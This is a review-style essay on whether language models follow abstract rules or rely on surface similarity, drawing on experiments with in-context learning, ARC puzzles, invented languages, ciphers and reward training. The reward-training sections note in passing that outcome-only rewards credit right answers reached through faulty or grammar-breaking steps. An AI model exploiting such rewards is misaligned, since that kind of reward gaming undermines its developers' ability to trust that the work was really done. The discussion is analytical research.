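The statement that error falls smoothly with scale describes an average over all predictions, not which predictions improve. Bugallo's account, taken literally, is more specific. Where surface matching and a rule give different answers, small models should give the surface answer and large models the rule's answer. Large models should also do about as well with unfamiliar items as with familiar ones. The change should come with size even when the training data and the number of training steps stay the same.

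A switch from surface matching to following the rule could easily go unnoticed in an average. Suppose the two agree on 90 questions out of 100 and give opposite answers on the other 10. A complete switch would raise overall accuracy only from 90% to 100%, but accuracy on those 10 would rise from zero to 100%. So the useful experiments are the ones that include questions on which surface matching and the rule disagree.

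Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment using a classic problem in English grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the speaker has to move the main auxiliary verb, "does". Moving the first auxiliary, "doesn't", gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in the training data were consistent with both procedures, but the two gave different results on the test sentences. A network that always moved the main auxiliary would score 100%, and one that always moved the first would score zero.

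Eighty networks of each depth were trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, applying neither procedure consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored zero. This supports Bugallo in one respect, since extra depth alone made the networks more systematic. But contrary to his account, the small networks did not follow the surface procedure, and the large ones that scored zero followed it perfectly.

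It is also debatable whether moving the first auxiliary counts as surface matching. Zhao and colleagues call it a superficial heuristic, but "move the first auxiliary" works for any words, so by the definition used for ABA strings it is also an abstract rule, though not the one English uses. Greater capacity made the networks more consistent but did not determine which rule they followed. The rule depended partly on the random seed and partly on the other sentences in the training data. Average accuracy was nearly zero when none of those sentences had the kind of structure that favours the English rule, and about 80% when only a tenth of them did.

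### Comparing models with word-sequence counts

Surface matching has a precise version for ordinary text, called an n-gram model. It predicts a word from how often that word has followed the previous n − 1 words. A trigram model, for example, uses

p(apples | boy loves) = count of "boy loves apples" / count of "boy loves"

A unigram model predicts words only from how common they are. If small language models rely on matching surface patterns, their predictions should resemble those of n-gram models, and large models' predictions should not.

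Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes experiments in which Tyler Chang and colleagues tracked how closely the predictions of language models with about 124 million parameters matched those of simpler n-gram models during training. The language models first came to resemble a unigram model, which uses only word frequencies, at around step 1,000. Their similarity to models based on sequences of two, three, four and five words then peaked in that order. After that, their predictions moved away from those of all the n-gram models.

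Differences in frequency can explain the order without any appeal to capacity. Most five-word sequences are much rarer than common words, so a network receives far fewer corrections for each one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion possible pairs and far more sequences of five.

Something like the change Bugallo describes does happen, but within a single model as it trains. The number of parameters stays the same while training time and the amount of text grow together. According to Trott, other researchers have since found the same sequence in models of many sizes, so a small model doesn't remain an n-gram model for lack of parameters. A model can also move beyond five-word counts without following rules. If it treats "apples" and "oranges" as similar, and so expects "oranges" where it has only seen "apples", it is no longer counting exact sequences but is still responding by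 similarity.

Trott also reports comparisons between different sizes of Pythia, a set of open models trained on the same text in the same order. During training, models that differ only in their starting parameters grow more alike, then less alike, then more alike again. The last phase is clearer in larger models. Trott suggests that the early agreement reflects simple word counts, and that the later agreement might mean the models are converging on the same account of how language works. The later agreement could equally mean that they are all getting better at predicting the same text, since predictions that are close to the truth must be close to each other.

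Trott and a colleague made a more direct comparison using ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They found attention heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that determines its meaning, and disabling these heads made the models worse at telling the meanings apart. In smaller models, the heads stopped working well when the determining word was in a different position or was a different part of speech, so they may have been attending only to the previous word. Such changes affected heads in larger models less. The models had the same training text and differed only in size, so this is some of the better evidence that size favours more abstract mechanisms, though it covers only one simple skill in a handful of models.

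### Reversed labels

A language model's training data often pairs the word "positive" with praise. If the examples in a prompt label favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", the model can follow either the association it learned in training or the examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using 16 examples of each label. They scored answers by the true labels, so a model that follows the reversal should score below 50%.

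When the labels were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the ordinary labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. Small models changed little. The largest GPT-3, despite its 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing, so it had stopped following the ordinary labels without adopting the reversed ones.

The OpenAI models differ in training as well as size, and the company had not said how large text-davinci-002 was. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data. The larger PaLM models also followed reversed labels more, with accuracy falling as low as 31%. This is close to what Bugallo's account predicts, because a model that follows the examples is using something like the relation "give the label that went with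 sentences of this kind", whatever the label is.

Training on instructions largely removed the effect. Versions of PaLM that Google had trained to follow written instructions adopted reversed labels no better than chance, even at 540 billion parameters. Instruction training normally uses labels with their ordinary meanings, so it presumably strengthens the habit of relying on those meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. Afterwards, models of every size tested were much better at following reversed labels, although the training had not included any. So the right training data can give a model some of the ability it would otherwise gain from more parameters.

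Later work has not produced a clear minimum size. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot reverse their labels at all. The main evidence is an "override rate" of zero, but the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reverse. The accuracies are more informative. With eight examples, an instruction-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 92.5% on film reviews with ordinary labels and 47.4% with reversed ones. It had therefore moved about halfway towards the reversed labels, as the largest GPT-3 did, with a quarter as many examples as Jerry Wei and colleagues used. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters got better at some reversed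 tasks as the prompt included more examples, although improvement alone doesn't show that they mostly followed the new labels.

The measurement objection applies here too, because accuracy changes only when the reversed label becomes more probable than the ordinary one. A small model could come much closer to following the examples without any change in its accuracy. Gao and Gao avoided this problem by measuring the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities. That may be why they saw an effect of model size in models with at most 8 billion parameters, a range in which Jerry Wei and colleagues had seen almost none.

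Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer an explanation that involves no switch to rules. In their simplified networks, a small network uses only the most important features of its input, while a larger one also uses less important features, which makes it more sensitive to errors in the prompt. Experiments with Llama models fit this. But the explanation accounts for sensitivity to random wrong labels better than it accounts for the effect of consistently reversed labels. In the linear version of their network, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing every label exactly reverses the prediction, whatever the network's size. The simplified network has no learned tendency to give the usual labels, which a real model has to overcome.

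*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes recognising a familiar task from learning a new one, and finds that the two abilities compete during pretraining. A suitably weighted combination of two small models outperformed a single model more than twice as large. If this is right, some of the advantage of large models may come from a better balance between two abilities that small models also have.

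### Property induction

People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales. Psychologists call this property induction. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) studies how property induction develops in language models, varying model size and the amount of earlier training separately.

Researchers invented eight creatures, arranged them in a family tree, and made up words for the creatures and their properties. Creatures on the same branch shared properties. The researchers mixed sentences about the creatures into ordinary text and continued training existing models on the mixture. One creature also had an extra property that the text never mentioned for its closest relative. A model that had learned the tree should give that relative a higher probability of having this property than of having the extra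 properties of more distant creatures. The researchers measured the gap in log-probability. For instance, probabilities of 2% and 0.5% would give a gap of log 4, or about 1.4. Because this measure is smooth, strict scoring could not have created the results.

The models learned the tree from next-token prediction alone. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text, the gap disappeared. The gap was larger in models that had more pretraining before training on text about the creatures. But when the sentences about the creatures stayed the same, larger models showed a smaller gap. Among Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest had one of the largest gaps, and in the OLMo 2 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had a larger gap than the 7-billion-parameter model.

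Sobotka and colleagues think that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they gain little from grouping the creatures. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster, and they were slower to generalise. If so, greater capacity delays generalisation here, while more training promotes it. Comparing only a small model trained briefly with a large model trained for longer could not show these opposing effects.

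Bugallo could reply that property induction isn't a rule in the relevant sense. The models' internal representations of related creatures became more similar, so a property may have spread from one creature to another by similarity, as an associationist would expect. That is a fair objection, and it makes the experiment better evidence about generalisation than about abstract rules. But on that reading, the smaller models were better at a kind of surface matching based on learned similarity and the larger ones stored more facts one by one, neither of which is a move towards rules.

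Size did seem to help when the information was in the prompt. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model could not even copy a property from the prompt when the same creature came up again, so the researchers used models with 1 billion parameters here. When the prompt repeated a conflicting family tree a few times, these models followed it instead of the tree they had trained on. They overrode a learned habit at a much smaller size than the models Jerry Wei and colleagues studied, though the habit was also far newer than the meaning of "positive".

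These results seem to conflict with those of Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, whose larger models learned rare rules better than smaller ones did. The difference may be due to the data. The rules in that study appeared rarely, whereas Sobotka and colleagues repeated the facts about their eight creatures in every batch, which made the facts easy to memorise and unlikely to be forgotten.

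## How abstract the rules of current models are

The intended rule for the ABA strings is nearly unambiguous, but harder puzzles usually allow several rules. A model can reach the right answer through the intended rule, through another rule that fits the examples, or through similarity to something in its training text. Since 2025, researchers have run tests on large models that help distinguish these possibilities.

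### The rules that models state

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a collection of 480 simpler puzzles of the same kind, covering 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different".

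Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave ConceptARC to three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. They had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

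| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73.0% | About 7% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest objects, breaking ties by colour number, which fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the least frequent numbers and took the second smallest of them, which happened to be right.

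"Remove the two smallest objects" is an abstract rule but not the intended one, like "move the first auxiliary". A rule that depends on the colour numbers is different, because the researchers chose those numbers arbitrarily when they wrote the puzzles down, and the rule fails if someone renumbers the colours.

The comparison with people is weaker than the table suggests. People saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would also use the numbers if shown them. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the figure for people could be as high as 26%, about the same as for o3.

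A stated rule might also have little to do with how the model produced its grid. Beger and colleagues found that the grid agreed with the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. But when each model attempted 48 test grids three times each, the stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

Scoring only the grids can also understate how often a model identifies the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but got only 29% of the grids right.

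### Applying one rule many times

A model that has found a puzzle's rule should be able to apply it to any new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning models that anyone can download, using 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

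The model got some grids right and others wrong in 70% of the puzzles. If it had solved either all ten grids or none in each puzzle, with the same overall accuracy, it would have solved all ten in 63% of them. Some of the errors may be slips, since a model that has the right rule but makes a mistake on one grid in 20 would complete all ten only about 60% of the time. Without people's scores on the same puzzles, it is hard to say how much of the inconsistency is unusual.

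Size mattered within a family of models, since the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 got only 33% of the grids right. But parameter count cannot explain why Qwen3-32B, an older model with more parameters than the best one, got 10.5%, about a sixth of the best model's score.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network with just 18 million parameters on the puzzles' own examples. With three examples per puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right and completed 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it got 77% right and completed 58%, more than any of the large models. That comparison is unfair to the large models, which had only three examples and did not train on these puzzles. The small network's improvement resembles the result with pigeons, since in both cases the learner did better with more examples while its capacity stayed the same.

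Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. As well as solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five others:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a changed grid to a possible original

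The five models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since one that passes each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. On 50 puzzles the researchers wrote themselves, the models passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

The paper also reports that models often contradict a rule they have written correctly as a program. The models did each test in a new conversation, where they could not see the program, so the result shows that a model can get the rule right in one conversation and fail to use it in another. When the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the ARC puzzles. Low agreement is expected here, because a program that is right in every case can never agree with a wrong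 answer. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and all three companies have since released stronger models, so current models may do better.

Wrong answers can reveal a rule. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, started from a correct program for each ARC puzzle and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that a person or a model had given. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape red. A common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape instead, following a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

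This method reproduced about half of people's errors and between 52% and 63% of the models'. For both, the edited programs tended to be shorter than the correct ones, even after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten programs. So when models get these puzzles wrong, they often seem to be following a rule that is too simple, much as people do. But they did not usually fail on the same puzzles as people.

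GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 25% of the grids right at low reasoning effort and 72% at high effort, and its errors at high effort came from less simplified rules. People averaged 60% on a first attempt, and Qwen3.5-27B got 81%. Reasoning effort changes how many intermediate steps a model writes but not its parameters, so a failure at low effort is poor evidence that the model lacks the capacity for a rule.

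### Learning logical rules from examples

Psychologists have long studied how people learn rules such as "blue or small" from examples. In one task, a learner sees one to five shapes, guesses which are "wudsy", then sees the right answers before the next set. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman gave this task to language models, describing the shapes in words, in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025; published in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026). An earlier study had collected answers from about 22 people for each of the 112 rules in the task.

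For 34 of the rules, whether an object is wudsy depends only on its own size, colour and shape. The other 78 also involve the rest of the set, as in "one of the smallest". These are closer to the ABA rule, because a small circle can be wudsy in one set and a large circle in another. By the last quarter of the examples, the average accuracies were as follows.

| | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the whole set |
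|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 97% | 78% |
| Llama2-70b | 92% | 74% |

Gemma-7B did better than Llama2-70b with a tenth of the parameters, which is one more reason not to explain rule learning by size alone.

Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each set. For rules about the object alone, its labels matched its stated rule 96% of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one only 44% of the time. For rules about the whole set, its final rule was never equivalent to the true one. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", GPT-4's final rule listed large objects, medium triangles, and small rectangles or triangles. That rule gave the right label for only 35% of the objects GPT-4 had seen. A statistical model with built-in logical operators recovered 82% of the rules about the object alone and 23% of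 the rules about the whole set.

GPT-4 seems to have described the objects labelled "wudsy" so far instead of the relation that made them wudsy. People may do the same. The earlier study found that people's descriptions were much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using, so nobody knows how often their stated rules would match the true ones.

When Loo and colleagues tuned Gemma-7B on people's answers, it predicted people's answers to new lists better than the statistical model did, accounting for 85% of the variance. The fit was just as good for 20 rules left out of the tuning, but tuning barely helped with two rules of a new kind, which depended on whether a shape had the majority or the minority colour. They argue that language models may offer a new theory of human logical concepts that does not start from built-in logical operators. But *More accurate behavioral predictions with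 hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a network that first learned to imitate a statistical model of this kind and then learned from people's answers. This network also predicted people's answers better than any of 21 such models. So a good fit does not show whether logical operators are involved.

Language models can now state rules about a whole set, which GPT-4 failed to do. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) gave models several small collections of objects, with properties and relations between them, and labelled some objects in each. The model had to write one logical formula that picked out the labelled objects in every collection. Most of the formulas need words like "every" and "some", as in "everything this object points to also points to something". On 375 such problems, GPT-4o solved 0%, GPT-5.4 43.5%, Grok 4 50.7%, and the best conventional search program 65.9%.

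A formula can fit all the given collections without being the rule that produced the labels, so Batzoglou also tested the successful formulas on new collections. GPT-5.4's formulas were right on 92.6% of the new collections when they were about as short as the original rule, but on only 24.8% when they were longer. When different models solved the same problem with formulas of different lengths, the shorter ones were also more accurate on new collections. The long formulas often handled the given cases one by one, which is close to memorising them in logical notation.

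### Invented languages

Some critics of language models hold that the models only recombine word patterns from their training text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests a strong form of this view by giving models descriptions of invented languages that break the usual patterns, without sample sentences. One prompt described a language whose word parts are letter pairs that are rare in English, and asked for a story in it. A control prompt listed the same letter pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. A model that only echoed its prompt should use the pairs about equally often in both stories.

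GPT-4o did not do this. In a typical story in the invented language, the listed pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs, compared with 0.2% in the English story. The figures were 71% and 0.6% for OLMo, and 63% and 2.1% for a Qwen model with reasoning switched on. Llama, the only one of the five models without further training after pretraining, showed no reliable difference.

Another language required every verb to come with a second, specially marked verb. All five models produced such pairs, and they chose less similar verbs when the rule required the second to be unrelated to the first. In two translation tasks, some models matched the answer exactly, even when it shared no characters with the prompt.

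This is good evidence that the models do more than echo their prompts or repeat common word sequences, but weaker evidence for more ambitious claims. The main statistical comparison for the translations was with random strings, which are easy to beat. The aim was to show that rule-following occurs, so there are no human scores for comparison. The models are also much less capable than current ones, but that matters less when they succeed than when they fail.

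The models also showed some surface matching on the control prompt. Every model used the rare pairs slightly more often in an English story when the prompt listed them, even though they were irrelevant to the story.

### Made-up adjectives and familiar answers

English speakers turn "selfish" into "selfishness" and "available" into "availability". *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tests whether a language model chooses between these endings by rule or by similarity to known words. The researchers made up 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and had GPT-J, an open model from 2021, choose "-ness" or "-ity" for each. They then compared its choices with those of two simpler models fitted to the same training text. One extracts rules about word endings and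 applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores words and picks the ending that the most similar ones take.

For adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", two classes that each nearly always take a single ending, the rule model and the similarity model agreed and matched GPT-J equally well. Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary more. For the made-up word "pepulative", the rule model chose "-ity", because most words in "-tive" take it. But "pepulative" resembles "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text while "manipulativity" occurs 26 times. GPT-J chose "-ness", and the similarity model did too when it counted every occurrence of a word.

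Overall, the similarity model matched GPT-J on 70% of the "-ous" adjectives, compared with 66% for the better version of the rule model. For the "-ive" adjectives the figures were 69% and 66%, and that difference could be due to chance.

The second piece of evidence comes from real words. If GPT-J formed "selfishness" by a rule, its confidence in the word should not depend on how often the word occurs. But it was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times in its training text than about those that occurred ten times or fewer, even for the most regular endings. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it handles none of these endings by rule. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that stored common nouns and also had a rule for new ones would show the same effect. The evidence from made-up words is more relevant, and there the similarity model's advantage is only a few percentage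 points.

Similarity may also be the right way to do this task. Of the simpler models, a similarity model again best matched the choices of 22 English speakers, but this one counted each word once, however often it occurred. It matched the speakers' majority choice on 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones, compared with 63% and 50% for GPT-J and only 44% and 40% for GPT-4. The more advanced model was further from people, apparently because it relied even more on how often particular words occur. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and this result does not establish how current models choose.

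Frequency can matter even when a task has an exact rule. McCoy and colleagues predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), reasoning that training to predict text should make a model sensitive to how probable an answer is, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. A shift cipher, for example, moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". Decoding it takes the same steps whether the message is a common sentence or an odd one.

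Reasoning training reduced this problem but did not remove it, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, correctly decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable ones. It also wrote more intermediate text when the answer was improbable. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may now be much smaller, at least on short ciphers.

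### How one model can show both

A rule and a habit can both contribute to the same prediction. Since every layer of a transformer adds to the same vector, one part of the network can raise the score of the token that the rule requires while another raises the score of whatever usually comes next. Suppose a model decodes a cipher one letter at a time, and the rule gives the right letter a lead of 5 over its only serious rival. In a common message, habit adds 1.5 to this lead, and in an odd message it takes away 1.5. The probability of the right letter is then

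1/(1 + e^(−6.5)) ≈ 99.8% in the common message

1/(1 + e^(−3.5)) ≈ 97.1% in the odd message

If errors on different letters are independent, the model decodes a whole 20-letter message correctly 97% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. The rule contributes equally in both cases. This example is invented, and nobody has shown that o1's errors arise this way, but it shows that frequency can have a large effect on accuracy even when the model uses a rule that works for every message. If o1's errors do arise this way, the wrong letters should tend to turn odd messages into more ordinary ones, which researchers could check.

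The heads that carry roles contain traces of particular tokens, so another possibility is that the rule itself is not fully abstract. If so, the lead of 5 would shrink for unfamiliar items. A model may also use different processes for different tasks, such as similarity to choose a noun ending and something closer to a rule to decode a cipher. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

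All of them fit poorly with the idea that a network stops relying on surface matching once it is large enough. Large models keep an enormous number of specific associations that help them predict text, and these can still influence answers after the model has learned a rule. Extra training or reasoning may often work by changing how much weight the rule gets.

### What machine-found proofs show

Mathematics provides the most demanding examples of rule-following. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the company's system, which runs an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional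 Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026). Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from formal rules, has checked the first proof and the main result of the second.

These systems can therefore produce long arguments in which every step obeys a rule, on problems whose solutions nobody had written down. Retrieving stored answers cannot explain this. But Lean checks only the finished proof. It would accept the same proof whether the system applied rules of inference throughout or proposed steps because they resembled steps in known proofs and discarded the ones that failed.

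## Reward training and rules given in words

The result of a Lean proof check can also serve as a reward in training. Developers give a language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known solutions or coding tasks with tests, and reward the answers that pass. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it was one of the main methods behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The model sees no worked solutions and learns only from the results of its own attempts, in line with the law of effect.

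GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. The training program scores each attempt 1 or 0, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one counts as about +1.7 and each wrong one as about −0.6. If only one is right, it counts as about +2.6, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. The score usually depends only on the final answer, so a right answer reached through faulty steps gets the full reward.

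Reward training could teach a model a new abstract rule, or make it use a rule from pretraining more often. The number of parameters stays the same during training, so neither gain can come from added capacity.

### Many attempts at the same problem

One way to tell these apart is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it sometimes succeeds, reward training may only have made those successes more common. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

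1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and reward training raises this to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reward-trained versions of them on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the originals caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems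 within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

The original models might have guessed their rare correct answers, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. They checked 25 school maths problems that the original model got right less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that current reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

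The evidence that models solved fewer problems after reward training is strong, but the claim that they gained no new ways of reasoning is less secure. To test whether the original model could have produced the trained model's solutions, Yue and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to them, but for only two competition problems. Also, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so it would produce any solution given enough attempts. A solution with a probability of one in a million has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. It seems reasonable to call an ability new if the original model almost never shows it within a number of attempts that someone could actually run.

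Under the law of effect, we would also expect a narrower range of behaviour. A cat that has learned to go straight to the wire loop no longer does other things that might have opened a different box.

### Learning to combine known functions

The maths problems that Yue and colleagues used resemble much pretraining text, so the original models may have had little left to learn. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore made up a task using 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_15 puts brackets around every character, and func_16 removes a character that repeats the one before it. When a problem combines functions, their order matters. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives «a»«b», while the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b».

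Yuan and colleagues first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model individual functions. They then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that combined two functions. They used only some of the functions in this training and tested the model on combinations of the others. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model had never trained on problems that long.

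The rule "work out the inner function, then apply the outer one to the result" is abstract because it holds for any functions. The test also resembles the reversed-roles test in the ABA task, because the model knew the functions but had not practised combining them.

The reward and the type of problem both mattered. A model rewarded only on single-function problems got about 90% of them right but almost none of the three-function problems. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions. A model trained this way on the same two-function problems never got more than 2.6% of the three-function problems right.

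On the harder, five-function problems, the reward-trained model's lead over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with a single attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. On one- and two-function problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a new skill.

Before reward training, more than half of the model's wrong answers to three-function problems ignored the combination altogether. Afterwards none did, and the most common error was to get one of the individual functions wrong. The skill of combining functions also carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35% without any reward training on Countdown, but only if the model had already learned the basics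 of the game.

This is good evidence that reward made Llama apply a rule where it had not done so before. It is weaker evidence that reward created the rule, because Llama's pretraining data must have included a lot of code with one function inside another.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled more of what the model had seen, though they too started from an existing model (Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters). The model did arithmetic on an 11-hour clock, with arbitrary symbols for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers first gave the model short problems with solutions that went through the steps forward, backward, or in a mixture of the two. Then they rewarded it for correct answers to longer problems.

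| Methods in the worked solutions | Accuracy before reward training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods had been choosing between them at random. Reward training taught it to work forward when it had the starting number and backward when it had the result. This is almost exactly Skinner's three-term contingency, with the kind of problem replacing the light that signals when a rat will be rewarded for pressing a lever. Reward training also raised the score of the model that knew only the backward method from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to that method, but its score on the others stayed at about 12%, and it never discovered the forward method.

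In a further experiment, the problems had three to five parts, and each part could depend on the answer to an earlier one. Reward training helped considerably, but only if the worked solutions had included two-part problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The difference may come from the size of the step. Yuan and colleagues began by rewarding combinations of two functions, whereas the model that didn't improve here went straight from single problems to chains of at least three. It may never have completed a chain, and so never earned a reward. Rewarding two-part problems first would test this explanation, although the models in the two studies also differed in size and earlier training.

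### New shortcuts in an invented grammar

Researchers can be certain what a model has seen before reward training only if they pretrain it themselves. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small transformer on an invented grammar with 20 symbols. Each rule lets one symbol expand into a short string, or lets that string contract back into the symbol. The pretraining text contained only single steps of this kind, one after another.

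In reward training, the model received a long string and had to contract it to a given symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, solutions that applied one rule at a time exceeded this limit. The original model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. After reward training, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

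The model did so by combining steps into shortcuts. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can become "a" directly. Early in training, the model mostly got better at single steps. Shortcuts became common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500 rounds. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had used before.

An attempt earned the full reward if it had the right format and ended in the right symbol, even if its shortcuts broke the grammar. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid steps, and Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why reward training produced fewer. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so the model learns to copy the step. GRPO also uses the failures, and it makes the step less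 likely because the step appears in 75% of the failures but only 50% of the successes. Thorndike abandoned the half of the law of effect that said bad outcomes weaken the responses that led to them, but that half seems to have been useful here.

Of the experiments on training, this one comes closest to Bugallo's claim that training selects the rule. A valid shortcut works wherever its string occurs, so it tends to succeed more often than an invalid one. But the model developed shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining text often contained several contractions in a row. Text with as many contractions but fewer in a row did not have this effect.

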